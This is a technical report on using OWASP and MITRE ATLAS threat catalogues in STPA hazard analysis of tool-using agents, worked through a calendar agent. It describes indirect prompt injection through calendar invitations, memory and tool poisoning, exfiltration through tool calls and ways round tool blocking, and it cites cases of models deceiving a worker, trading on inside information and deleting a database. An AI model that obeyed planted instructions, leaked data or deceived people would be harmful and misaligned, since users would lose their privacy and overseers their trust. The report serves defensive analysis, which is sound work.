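# Using agentic AI threat catalogues in the hazard analysis of tool-using agents

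## Agents, threats and hazards: the background

An AI agent is software in which a language model decides, step by step, which tools to call to carry out a task. A tool is a function or outside service, such as one that sends emails or queries a database. Companies have begun to use agents to handle customers' bookings and cancellations and to analyse business data. The access an agent needs for this work also allows it to leak a confidential file or overwrite a record that somebody needed.

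Security specialists publish threat catalogues, which list ways to attack a class of systems and give each a name, a description and usually some countermeasures. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes one for agents, and the American research organisation MITRE maintains another, ATLAS, for AI systems in general. Safety engineers use hazard analysis, in which they name the outcomes they want to prevent, then look for system actions that could lead to them. The catalogues contain knowledge that an analyst of agents needs, but their order does not suit hazard analysis, so someone has to adapt the material.

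### How a tool-using agent works

An agent runs in a loop. The program around the model sends it the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text containing the tool's name and inputs. The program carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model reads on the next round. The loop ends when the model produces an answer without another tool call.

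The text that the model reads on a given round is its context. It usually contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier calls, and any part of it can influence what the model produces next. The output of one tool can therefore steer the choice of the next tool and supply its inputs. For this reason, *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) attributes the risk more to combinations of tool calls than to single calls.

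A context lasts only as long as the session, so many agents also have a long-term memory, a store outside the model where the program saves notes. The program can copy some of these notes back into the context weeks or months later. To act on a mailbox or a database, an agent also needs credentials, such as an access token, which prove to the outside service that the caller has permission. The service can check the token but not why the agent made the call. Many developers now connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for declaring tools to agents and calling those tools.

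### A calendar agent and an accident

Doshi and colleagues use a small agent as their motivating example, and it is simple enough to carry a whole analysis. Its job is to resolve scheduling conflicts each time the user edits the calendar. It has three tools:

- `list_events` returns all events with their details.
- `update_event` changes the details of an event.
- `send_email` sends an email to an address.

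A conventional program could do some of this, but a scheduling conflict rarely has one right solution. Resolving it may require delaying a meeting, cancelling it or negotiating a new time by email, and a language model gives the program the flexibility to do any of these.

In a hypothetical case from Doshi and colleagues, a user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease from noon to one o'clock the next day. The appointment conflicts with a work meeting with a colleague named Bob. The agent proposes moving the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and discloses the details of the medical appointment.

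No one attacked the system in this example. The user approved the new time, and all three tools worked as described. The private title was in the context because the agent needed the list of events to find the conflict, and it reached the email because nothing kept it out. The example is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence of how often agents do this, but it does show that such a disclosure can happen without an attacker or a broken component.

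The worked example in the following sections adds one component to the original, a long-term memory of scheduling preferences. The memory might hold notes such as "no meetings before ten" or "Bob's meetings can move without asking". The agent reads these notes whenever it resolves a conflict and adds to them when the user expresses a new preference.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives instructions and data as one stretch of text. Developers can mark which part came from the user and which part from a web page, but this does not guarantee that the model will follow only the user's instructions. In prompt injection, attackers exploit this by placing text where the model will read it and may treat it as an instruction.

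In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the agent through the same channel as any other user. An airline customer, for example, might tell the airline's support agent that the refund rules no longer apply and that it should pay out in full. Direct injection matters most where the user has fewer rights than the agent. Someone who owns a personal calendar gains little by tricking the agent into revealing their own appointments.

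Indirect prompt injection is the greater worry for the calendar agent. The attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. If anyone can send the user an invitation, an attacker can send one whose description asks the agent to email the week's events to an outside address. At the next scheduling conflict, `list_events` brings that description into the context, and the model may well respond by calling `send_email`. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, because the agent acts under its own valid credentials.

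Doshi and colleagues cite a similar real case on GitHub, the code-hosting service, in which injected instructions caused an agent to read sensitive files in a private repository and then publish their contents in a public commit or pull request. Reading a file and publishing a change are both routine for a coding agent, but the leak came from doing one after the other.

Developers can add a second model that screens text and tool calls for signs of an attack. This makes an attack more likely to be caught, but Doshi and colleagues argue that a persistent attacker may need to succeed only once. Developers can also require the user to confirm every action, but people who see too many confirmation requests stop reading them.

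### Losses, hazards and unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that examines control actions and feedback as well as component failures. Older methods such as fault tree analysis mostly assume that an accident begins when a part fails, and they combine the parts' failure probabilities. Leveson and Thomas (2018) object in the *STPA Handbook* that software doesn't fail at random, and that many accidents happen while every component meets its requirements.

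The Mars Polar Lander's software was supposed to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the legs detected landing. Deploying the legs produced a false signal, which the software interpreted as a touchdown, and it stopped the engines about 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes the accident as a chain in which wrong feedback led to a wrong belief that the spacecraft was on the ground, then to a command that was unsafe because the spacecraft was in the air, and then to the crash.

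A controller is anything that issues commands to something else. Its "beliefs", in the technical sense used here, are its process model, the information it uses to make decisions about that thing. An agent's process model is its context and memory. An instruction hidden in an invitation corrupts the process model, and so does a note that was saved to memory in good faith but is now out of date.

Leveson and Thomas define four terms that the rest of the analysis depends on.

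A *loss* involves something of value to stakeholders, who may be a system's users or other people it affects. Examples include death, injury and leaks of sensitive information. For the calendar agent, two losses are enough to start with: disclosure of private information (L-1) and people missing meetings that matter to them (L-2).

A *hazard* is a state of the system that, together with worst-case conditions around it, will lead to a loss. A nuclear plant that releases radioactive material is in a hazardous state even when the wind blows away from the town. Engineers distinguish hazards from losses because they can control the release but not the wind. In the calendar example, the first hazard (H-1) is that unauthorized people can read private event details. If Bob deletes the email unread, H-1 has occurred but L-1 has not. The second hazard (H-2) is that the calendar no longer matches what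 the attendees know.

A hazard must also be a state that the system never needs to be in. Leveson and Thomas reject "aircraft in flight" as a hazard, although flight can end in a loss, because preventing it would leave no reason to build aircraft. By the same reasoning, "the agent can read the calendar" is not a hazard, though a security reviewer might well list it as one.

An *unsafe control action* is a control action that leads to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment. The context matters because an action such as `send_email` is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. A *loss scenario* describes why an unsafe control action occurs, or why the system fails to carry out a safe one properly.

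### The four steps of STPA

The first step is to define the purpose of the analysis. The analysts list the stakeholders, ask what each one values, and turn each value into a loss. They then identify the hazards that could lead to those losses and invert each hazard into a constraint. For example, H-1 becomes the constraint that private event details must stay with the people entitled to them. At this stage, a constraint should leave open how the designers will meet it.

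In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with actions going down and feedback coming up. In the calendar agent's diagram, the user is at the top, the agent is below, and the calendar and the mail service are at the bottom. The agent has two roles, since it controls the calendar and is controlled by the user. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) notes that this dual role is a general feature of systems that contain AI. An arrow from the user to the agent means only that the user can give instructions, not that the agent will obey them.

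Even this small diagram shows that the agent can call `list_events` to check whether a calendar change took effect but has no similar check for email. None of its three tools can recall a message either.

The third step is to ask how each control action could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways, which the table applies to `send_email`.

| How the action is unsafe | Example for the calendar agent | Hazard |
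|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The agent moves a meeting and sends no email to one of the attendees | H-2 |
| The controller gives it | The agent emails the title of a private event to someone who is not attending that event | H-1 |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent announces a new time, and the calendar update then fails | H-2 |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent goes on negotiating by email after the attendees have agreed on a time | H-2 |

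The fourth way applies only to actions that have a duration. Sending a single email has none, so the example treats a whole negotiation as one continuing action. Leveson and Thomas regard the four categories as provably complete. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) uses a checklist of six categories, which divides largely the same cases more finely.

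A well-formed unsafe control action specifies the controller, the type, the action, the context and the hazard. The context must describe the actual conditions, not what the controller believes them to be. "The agent emails a private title to a non-attendee" is therefore correct, but "The agent emails a title that it wrongly classes as harmless" is not, because it includes a cause, and causes belong to the next step. An entry stays on the list even if a safeguard already exists, because STPA is a worst-case method and the safeguard may fail.

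In the fourth step, the analysts look for loss scenarios by working backwards from each unsafe control action. The agent might send the private title to Bob because the model does not infer from the title that the appointment is sensitive. `list_events` may also return titles without marking which are private, so the agent lacks the feedback it needs. Or the developer's instructions may tell the agent to explain every change in full. The analysts also have to consider actions that go wrong after a correct decision, such as a proper notification that the mail service never delivers.

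Leveson and Thomas bring attackers into the analysis only at this point. To cover security, they add one consideration to the search for causes, namely how an adversary could introduce a flaw into the controller's decision-making, or inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or obtain the feedback and the commands. The losses, hazards and unsafe control actions stay the same. The idea goes back to STPA-Sec, an extension of the method to security that Young and Leveson (2013) described in *Systems thinking for safety and security*. STPA-Sec shifts attention from the threat as the immediate cause of a loss to the structure that allowed the system to become vulnerable.

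Sources disagree about how much work STPA takes. Leveson and Thomas, who advocate the method, report that it took much less time and money than traditional methods in the comparisons made so far. Hong and colleagues describe it as labour-intensive, dependent on experts and a poor fit for teams that release software quickly. With help from a language model, they applied the first step to an application that recommends hiking trails and found 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. The handbook advises no more than about seven to ten hazards. Both accounts can be right, because Hong and colleagues deliberately included remote stakeholders and minor harms, but a team that doesn't limit which losses it considers at the start will have more work later.

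The team has to record the results in a hazard log, a running record of the identified hazards, their controls, the evidence for those controls and whether each hazard is closed. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* advises opening the log once the team has settled the system's boundaries and begun to identify hazards, and keeping it for the system's whole life. When a hazard no longer matters, the team marks its entry as closed rather than deleting it, so that later readers can trace the decision.

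### Two ways of ordering the same dangers

A threat catalogue is organized by what an attacker does and a hazard analysis by the losses that stakeholders want to prevent, so each can miss some cases. A catalogue would cover the invitation with hidden instructions, but it has no natural place for the email to Bob about the medical appointment, because there was no attack. An analyst who starts from loss L-1 will reach that email quickly, but may never think of the invitation without some knowledge of how attackers work.

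Attacks and losses also don't correspond one to one. The same planted invitation could make the agent disclose the week's appointments or quietly move a meeting so that someone misses it. Disclosure can result from an injected instruction, a corrupted memory, a misused credential or an ordinary mistake by the model. A team with a countermeasure for every entry in a catalogue therefore still doesn't know whether it has dealt with L-1. Nor can the team tell from the catalogue how serious an entry is for a particular agent. Hidden instructions can do little harm through an agent that only reads a public timetable, but a great deal through one that can send email in its owner's name.

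## What OWASP's agentic threat guidance contains

OWASP maintains two lists of threats to agents. The longer one, the T-list, makes up most of OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats and mitigations, and its entries are numbered T1 to T17. The shorter one, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, has entries numbered ASI01 to ASI10. "ASI" stands for the Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group that produced both lists. The T-list is more useful for hazard analysis because it describes how attacks unfold and gives examples. However, its entries are very different kinds of thing, and few of its examples are real events.

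### The T-list and its versions

OWASP published the first version on 17 February 2025. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Agent Threat Landscape* counts 15 entries in it. Version 1.1 followed in December 2025 and has 17. It added T16, which covers the protocols agents use to reach tools and each other, and T17, which covers third-party components such as models, libraries and prompts.

The list covers only threats that agents introduce or that take a new form in agents. For other threats, OWASP refers readers to its older lists, mainly the Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications. Prompt injection therefore has no T number. It appears as a means of attack in many T entries, but its own entry is LLM01 in the Top 10.

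For each threat, OWASP gives a short definition with countermeasures, a longer description and between two and six scenarios. The guide also contains six "playbooks" of countermeasures and three example threat models, for an office copilot, a set of home security cameras and an agent that processes expense claims. The table condenses the short definitions. Its last column, added for this report, shows what kind of thing each entry names.

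| Entry | What it covers | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| T1 Memory Poisoning | Attackers put false data into the agent's short-term or long-term memory | Cause |
| T2 Tool Misuse | Attackers get the agent to abuse its tools within its permissions | Misused ability |
| T3 Privilege Compromise | Attackers exploit badly managed roles and permissions | Weak defence |
| T4 Resource Overload | Attackers exhaust computing power, memory or outside services | Effect on the service |
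| T5 Cascading Hallucination Attacks | Plausible false information spreads and distorts decisions | Cause |
| T6 Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation | Attackers redirect the agent's plans or goals | Cause |
| T7 Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors | The agent takes harmful actions through deceptive reasoning or a misread goal | Cause |
| T8 Repudiation and Untraceability | Nobody can trace the agent's actions, because logs are insufficient | Missing defence |
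| T9 Identity Spoofing and Impersonation | Attackers act under the identity of an agent or a user | Weak defence |
| T10 Overwhelming Human in the Loop | Attackers exploit the limits of the people who review the agent's actions | Effect on people |
| T11 Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks | Attackers get harmful code to run (RCE is remote code execution) | Misused ability |
| T12 Agent Communication Poisoning | Attackers insert false information into messages between agents | Cause |
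| T13 Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems | A malicious or compromised agent acts outside normal monitoring | Attacker |
| T14 Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems | People exploit delegation and trust between agents | Attacker |
| T15 Human Manipulation | Attackers use the agent to mislead a user who trusts it | Effect on people |
| T16 Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse | Attackers exploit flaws in protocols such as MCP | Way in |
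| T17 Supply Chain Compromise | A harmful component becomes part of the agent | Way in |

### Choosing entries for a given agent

OWASP doesn't expect every team to study all 17. It provides a decision path of six questions, and each "yes" brings in a group of entries:

1. Does the agent decide for itself which steps will achieve its goals? (T6, T7, T8)
2. Does it rely on stored memory for its decisions? (T1, T5)
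3. Does it act through tools, system commands or outside services? (T2, T3, T4, T11, T16, T17)
4. Does the system rely on authentication to verify users, tools or services? (T9)
5. Does it need people in order to achieve its goals or work properly? (T10, T15)
6. Does it rely on several interacting agents? (T12, T13, T14)

For the calendar agent, the first five answers are yes. It chooses its own steps, consults its notes, calls three tools, presents credentials to the calendar and mail services, and asks the user to approve new times. Only the sixth answer is no, so 14 of the 17 entries remain. The analyst can also remove T11, since none of the three tools runs code, and T16 if the developer has connected the tools without MCP or a similar protocol. The path does not make these distinctions, because its third question covers both sending an email and running a program.

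The path works as a reminder, but it rules out few threats because its questions are about which parts an agent has, and most useful agents have nearly all of them. The questions don't cover the harm those parts could do, so the path assigns T2 and T7 to both the calendar agent and an agent that only reads a public timetable.

### Causes, abilities, defences and effects

T1 is the easiest kind of entry for a hazard analyst to use because it fits directly into a loss scenario: false data in memory corrupts the agent's process model. The analyst can immediately ask who can write to the memory and which actions depend on it.

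T2 is less direct because it names an ability that somebody misuses. This makes it similar to an unsafe control action, but the entry leaves out the context. OWASP stresses that the agent stays within its permissions, so the call alone doesn't show that it is unsafe. For `send_email`, the analyst still has to work out which recipients, contents and circumstances lead to a hazard.

T8 is the absence of a defence, such as a log. A missing log does no direct harm, but people cannot correct or investigate what they cannot see, so in a control structure it belongs among the missing feedback. T10 and T15 concern people. In T10, a reviewer faces so many requests that they approve them by reflex. In T15, the agent tells a user something false, such as a supplier's "new" bank details, and the user makes the payment. Because the user takes the harmful action, an analyst who examines only the agent's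 tool calls will not find it.

This mixture means that a single accident can fall under several entries. Suppose that a malicious invitation leads the calendar agent to save the note "send all schedule changes to this outside address as well". Weeks later, the agent resolves a conflict and asks the user to confirm an email about the change. The user has confirmed dozens of such requests that week and doesn't look at the recipients. The email goes out, and no log records where the extra address came from. T1 covers the note, T2 covers the email, and T8 covers the missing record. The hasty approval is the weakness behind T10. All four entries apply to the same accident, which led to one loss, L-1.

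A team that scores the likelihood and severity of each entry separately would count this accident four times. The scores would not be comparable either, because memory poisoning is an event that may or may not happen, while inadequate logging is an existing condition of the system. Having the agent ask for fewer confirmations would reduce T10 but leave the poisoned note in place.

OWASP's own examples for the office copilot overlap in the same way. Under T2, an injected instruction makes the copilot search the user's data and send what it finds to the attacker in a calendar invitation. Under T6, instructions hidden in emails make it chain its tools to steal data instead of summarising the inbox. Under T9, an injected instruction makes it corrupt customer records in the user's name. In all three cases, the attacker plants text and the copilot makes tool calls it has permission to make. The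 T9 example involves no forged identity, since the copilot was already entitled to act for the user.

### Entries with more than one definition

T7, Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors, has two conflicting definitions in version 1.1. In the summary table, OWASP applies it to agents that develop harmful strategies "without direct malicious input". The longer description begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection or a model's tendency to get around constraints. The example threat models also differ on whether T7 involves an attacker. In the home camera example, there is no attacker, and the agent approves suspicious access requests because it puts the user's convenience above security. In the office copilot example, an attacker has the agent steal data while it shows the user a normal email summary.

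The choice between these definitions matters to a hazard analyst because the first makes T7 one of the few entries that could cover an accident without an attacker. Even under that definition, the email to Bob about the medical appointment is a borderline case. OWASP distinguishes T7 from "random error or prompt failure", so the email would qualify only if the agent had misread its goal, for instance by taking the request to resolve a conflict as permission to explain it. Under the second definition, a team might consider T7 closed once it had a good filter for injected text, though the filter would not stop the agent from emailing Bob. It is safer to record the two cases separately, since they need different controls.

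T5 has the same problem. OWASP's introduction describes cascading hallucination as something that can happen without an attacker. The agent produces a false statement, saves it, reads it again later and treats it as established. The summary table instead describes T5 as an attack that exploits this tendency, and all four scenarios in the longer description include an attacker. The calendar agent could easily make this kind of error without one. If it wrongly noted that Bob never minds a change, it might move his meetings for months without asking.

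The supply chain entry, T17, contradicts the guide's introduction, where OWASP says it has "not introduced a new threat" for the supply chain because the LLM list already covers the subject, and promises further research. That statement is probably left over from the first version. The guide shows other signs of hurried editing. OWASP announces four example threat models and five playbooks, but the guide contains three threat models and six playbooks. The entries are still usable, but a number such as "T7" is not enough to identify a threat in a hazard log. Analysts should also record the version and a one-sentence definition.

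### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP published the Top 10, a selection of the most critical risks, on 9 December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announces it together with version 1.1 of the T-list, which it describes as a minor update synchronised with the new list. The T-list thus remains the reference work, and the Top 10 is a starting point for busy teams. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) lists mapping to the T-list among the Top 10's goals. The matches in the table below come from comparing the two sets of definitions, so they are approximate and unofficial. The last column gives the cases that *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* names.

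| Entry | What goes wrong | Closest T entries | Named case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text changes the agent's goal | T6 | EchoLeak, a data leak through Microsoft's Copilot |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools harmfully | T2 | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent inherits or passes on too much authority | T3, T9 | None |
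| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside component changes the agent's behaviour | T17, T16 | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent produces or runs unsafe code | T11 | Auto-GPT code execution |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False content steers later tasks | T1 | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Attackers forge, alter or replay messages | T12, T16 | None |
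| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through linked agents | T5 | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent | T15, T10 | None |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A misaligned or compromised agent pursues its own course | T13, T7 | Replit |

None of the ten headings covers missing records, the subject of T8. Sotiropoulos recommends logging everything, but as a countermeasure. A team that works from the Top 10 alone could therefore treat records as one control among many and never ask which hazards it couldn't investigate without them. OWASP's scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, AIVSS, lists a separate section on "Agent Untraceability" in its contents.

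OWASP also classifies two incidents differently in the two lists. The T-list puts both under T17. In one, an attacker got a destructive prompt into Amazon Q, Amazon's coding agent. In the other, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. The Top 10 instead uses Amazon Q as an example of tool misuse and Replit as an example of rogue agents. Both classifications of Amazon Q are defensible, because the attacker came in through a component and wanted the agent to misuse its tools. Replit fits T17 poorly, because OWASP attributes the incident to poor separation between test and production, tools without a sandbox and unvalidated prompts, none of which is a compromised component.

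### What changed in 2026

OWASP's pages show no new edition of either agentic list in 2026. In late November 2026, OWASP (2025) still offered the December 2025 Top 10. The project did publish other material for agents. The *Agentic Security Initiative* page has a governance report, a review of exploits from the first months of 2026, and a crosswalk between the Top 10 and AIUC-1, a separate set of requirements. OWASP (2026) introduced an Agent Control Standard in September, and OWASP released *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a guide for builders and defenders, towards the end of the year.

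In August 2026, OWASP released a new Top 10 for LLM Applications with a different order. Many entries in the T-list refer to the 2025 edition by number, and those numbers no longer match the ranking. For example, supply chain was third in 2025, but SC World's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists excessive agency third and supply chain fourth. Excessive agency is the risk that a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, and OWASP names it as the risk most closely related to T2 and T3. Anyone who copies a reference such as "LLM03" or "LLM06" into a mapping should therefore keep the year.

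The new edition also distinguishes the LLM Top 10 more clearly from the agentic Top 10. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), OWASP's project leads treat the model as a component inside an application, and refer readers to the agentic Top 10 once the model has tools, memory and effects on other systems. The calendar agent therefore falls under the agentic list, although its susceptibility to planted instructions is still a weakness of the model, covered by LLM01.

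### The evidence behind the scenarios

The longer descriptions in the T-list contain 66 scenarios. Sixty of them identify no victim, date or source and are best read as illustrations. Under T2, for example, an attacker manipulates a booking system's function call so that it reserves 500 seats instead of one. This scenario is useful even if it has never happened, because it can prompt an analyst to check in the tool's code whether `send_email` would accept 500 recipients. STPA considers the worst case, so a scenario is worth including if every step in it is possible. Analysts cannot use such scenarios to estimate likelihood, because OWASP drew the T-list from earlier taxonomies, academic research and industry work, not from a count of incidents.

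The remaining six scenarios refer to something outside the guide. Two are the Amazon Q and Replit events. A third, about a "backdoor" that spreads from one agent to the next, links to a research paper. The other three are all under T7 and vary widely in quality.

The weakest example is the story of the military drone. OWASP writes that in a simulation a drone "reportedly" treated its operator's abort command as an obstacle to the mission, with lethal results. The story comes from a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force gave at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in May 2023. Within days, Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken, that he had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The guide still included the story two and a half years later. An analyst can keep it as a hypothetical case,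 but it is not evidence that an agent has ever behaved this way.

The other two are better supported by evidence. In one, an agent hires a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and claims to have a vision impairment. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes this exchange as part of a test before the model's release. The testers set the task, but the worker was real. In the other, an agent trades shares on inside information about a merger. OWASP gives no source for it, but it closely resembles a 2023 experiment by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which GPT-4 managed a simulated portfolio. Both show that a model could deceive or break a rule in a test, but not how often agents do so in ordinary work. Both also concern GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

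The cases in the Top 10 need similar care. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten risks are "not theoretical", but they name a case for only six of them. One of the named cases, the Auto-GPT example, had no victim. It was a demonstration by the security firm Positive Security, which used a web page it controlled to get an early open-source agent to run commands.

Counting incidents alone does not solve the problem, as OWASP's 2026 LLM list illustrates. For the first time, OWASP based 25 per cent of the ranking on recorded incidents, using 6,639 of them, and the other 75 per cent on a vote among practitioners. Prompt injection came first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend against injection so hard that few successful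 attacks reach the public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if the practitioners had overestimated the risk, and the figures are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Help Net Security reports that the voters ranked misinformation, meaning false or misleading output from the model, near the bottom, although it ranked near the top in the incident record. Security specialists seem to have underrated a danger that needs no attacker, and lists that depend on their judgment may well have the same bias. This gives hazard analysts a reason to keep looking for accidents like the email to Bob even when no entry covers them.

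The thin evidence matters more for some entries than for others. A team can check T1 against the calendar agent's design by finding out whether text from a stranger's invitation can end up in the stored notes. The team can't determine from a diagram whether the model will mention a medical appointment to a colleague, or mislead the user about having done so, so it has to run the agent on many conflicts that involve private events and read the emails it writes.

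## What MITRE ATLAS says about agents

In ATLAS, MITRE divides attacks into smaller steps and grades the evidence for each one, whereas most of OWASP's scenarios describe a whole attack and few name a real event. A hazard analyst can place a single step in a control structure more easily than a whole attack. However, ATLAS covers only what attackers do, so it is even less useful than OWASP's lists for analysing accidents.

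### How ATLAS is built

ATLAS has the same structure as ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. A *tactic* is an attacker's aim at some stage of an attack, such as Initial Access (getting into the system), Persistence (keeping a foothold there) or Exfiltration (getting data out). A *technique* is a way of achieving that aim, and some techniques have sub-techniques for variants. *Mitigations* are countermeasures. *Case studies* describe incidents and demonstrations as sequences of techniques. In the data file for July 2026, which appears to be the latest edition, MITRE (2026) lists 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques.

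The malicious invitation to the calendar agent's user could appear in ATLAS as a sequence of four steps:

1. The attacker sends an invitation that contains hidden instructions (AML.T0093, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application).
2. The model reads the invitation and follows the instructions (AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection).
3. The agent calls `list_events` and collects the week's appointments (AML.T0085.001, AI Agent Tools).
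4. The agent calls `send_email` and sends them to the attacker (AML.T0086, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation).

A sequence like this shows where a control could interrupt the attack. In February, MITRE (2026) applied the method to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. It mapped the attack patterns to ATLAS techniques, drew them as a flow and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Hazard analysts can look for chokepoints too, but they should consider accidents as well as attacks. A check on who receives private titles would stop both the attack above and the accidental email to Bob, because both disclosures go through `send_email`.

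The mitigations need adapting before they can be used in a hazard analysis. In its guardrails entry (AML.M0020), MITRE recommends validating tool calls and requiring human approval for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, privileged or visible to outsiders. Every email is visible to its recipient, so a developer who applied this literally would make the user approve all emails. The constraint derived from H-1 is narrower, since it would stop only emails that reveal private event details to people not entitled to them.

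### How the agent entries grew

The first techniques in ATLAS date from 2021, before today's kind of agent was common. In October 2023, MITRE added prompt injection and an entry called LLM Plugin Compromise, which it later renamed AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053). The first large group of agent entries followed in autumn 2025, when MITRE worked with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Zenity counts 14 new techniques and sub-techniques from this work. They cover poisoning context, altering configurations, stealing credentials, finding out what an agent can do, and collecting and exfiltrating data. The release notes in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) include one more, a prompt injection that a user action or system event triggers.

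That release had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. By November 2025 the totals had reached 84 and 56, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. Zenity also contributed five techniques to the first update of 2026. One covers destroying data through an agent's tools (AML.T0101), and another covers web pages that trick a browsing agent into clicking or copying something harmful (AML.T0100).

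The July file contains 33 techniques and sub-techniques with creation dates in 2026. In January, MITRE added techniques in which attackers deploy their own agents (AML.T0103) or take over an agent as a channel for commands (AML.T0108). It added tool poisoning (AML.T0110) in March and divided it into three sub-techniques in July. Because the catalogue changes between releases, a team should record the release along with the number, as with OWASP's lists. The numbers also need checking, since MITRE's entry on using stolen session cookies gives AML.T0103 as the number for stealing them, when the correct number is AML.T0113. The team should keep the "AML" prefix as well, because OWASP's T10 is about overwhelmed reviewers and AML.T0010 is about the supply chain.

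MITRE also labels each entry with the kinds of system it applies to. Of the 178 techniques and sub-techniques, 119 have the label "Agentic AI", but only 27 of those have no other label. The other 92 also apply to other kinds of AI system, and they include poisoned training data and tampered hardware.

These 27 are a good place to start, but some other techniques that apply to agents lack the label. Drive-by compromise (AML.T0078) includes the case of an agent that reads a web page with planted instructions, yet it is labelled only "Enterprise". The entry on using stolen session cookies (AML.T0091.001) covers access to an agent's control panel but is labelled only "Predictive AI", probably by mistake. Analysts should therefore also search the rest of the catalogue for the parts their agent has, such as a browser, a mailbox or a stored token.

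### The entries that matter most to a hazard analyst

**Poisoned context (AML.T0080)** corrupts the agent's process model. MITRE distinguishes two variants by where the malicious text stays. In the memory variant, the attacker gets the agent to save a false preference or an instruction that affects later sessions. Users change an agent's memory by talking to it, so injected text can change it too. In the thread variant, the text remains in one conversation, which may extend over several sessions. If several people share the conversation, one person's message can alter what the agent does for the others. The analyst therefore has to ask who could have written the planted text and whose requests it can influence.

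Some agents block certain tools during any turn in which they read untrusted text. An attacker can get around this by planting an instruction that takes effect only at the user's next request (AML.T0094).

**Changed configuration (AML.T0081).** An attacker who can edit the agent's configuration can rewrite the developer's instructions, redirect a tool to another service or turn off a confirmation step. The change affects every agent that uses the same configuration. It can also invalidate the hazard analysis. Analysts who treated the user's approval of new times as a control need to know which setting enforces that approval and who can change it.

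**Credentials from configuration (AML.T0083).** Developers often keep access tokens in configuration files. An attacker who copies the calendar agent's mail token can send email without involving the agent. In the control structure, the attacker becomes a second controller of the mail service, and no check inside the agent applies to the attacker's actions. An analyst who examines only the agent's own calls will miss this route.

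**Data collected and sent through tools (AML.T0085.001 and AML.T0086).** Hazard H-1 depends on where a later call can send the private titles the agent collects. Collection alone does not create the hazard, because the agent has to read those titles to find conflicts.

MITRE's definition of exfiltration covers any tool that can write, because an attacker can hide data in the inputs of a call that looks legitimate. For the calendar agent, `send_email` is the obvious channel, but `update_event` may be another. Suppose the attacker has invited the user to a meeting and the calendar service shows changes to all attendees. Injected instructions could then make the agent copy private titles into that meeting's description, so removing `send_email` would not eliminate the hazard.

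**Tool poisoning (AML.T0110).** The sub-techniques affect different parts of the control loop:

- *Definition poisoning* puts instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads when it decides what to call. The description can influence the agent even if the agent never calls that tool, and the user may not see the full text.
- *Implementation poisoning* changes the tool's code. MITRE gives the example of an email tool that sends the requested message and silently adds the attacker as a blind-copy recipient. The model has made a correct decision here, so a filter for injected text would not help, and a log of the model's calls would look normal.
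- *Response poisoning* corrupts the feedback, because the tool deliberately returns false data or instructions along with its result.

The malicious invitation is an example of what MITRE calls tool data poisoning (AML.T0099), not tool poisoning, because `list_events` correctly returns what a stranger wrote. The difference affects the choice of control. A review of the tool's code might reveal the extra recipient, but a review of `list_events` would find nothing wrong.

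### What the maturity grades mean

Since the autumn 2025 release, each technique has had one of three maturity grades, which MITRE defines by the strongest evidence for its use:

- *Feasible*: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated*: it has worked in a red-team exercise (an authorised attack that tests defences) or a demonstration on a realistic system.
- *Realized*: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

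Of the 27 entries labelled only "Agentic AI", 3 are Feasible, 16 Demonstrated and 8 Realized, so for most of them the best evidence is a demonstration. This is still more evidence than OWASP offers for most of its scenarios, and it is useful when a colleague doubts that an attack is possible.

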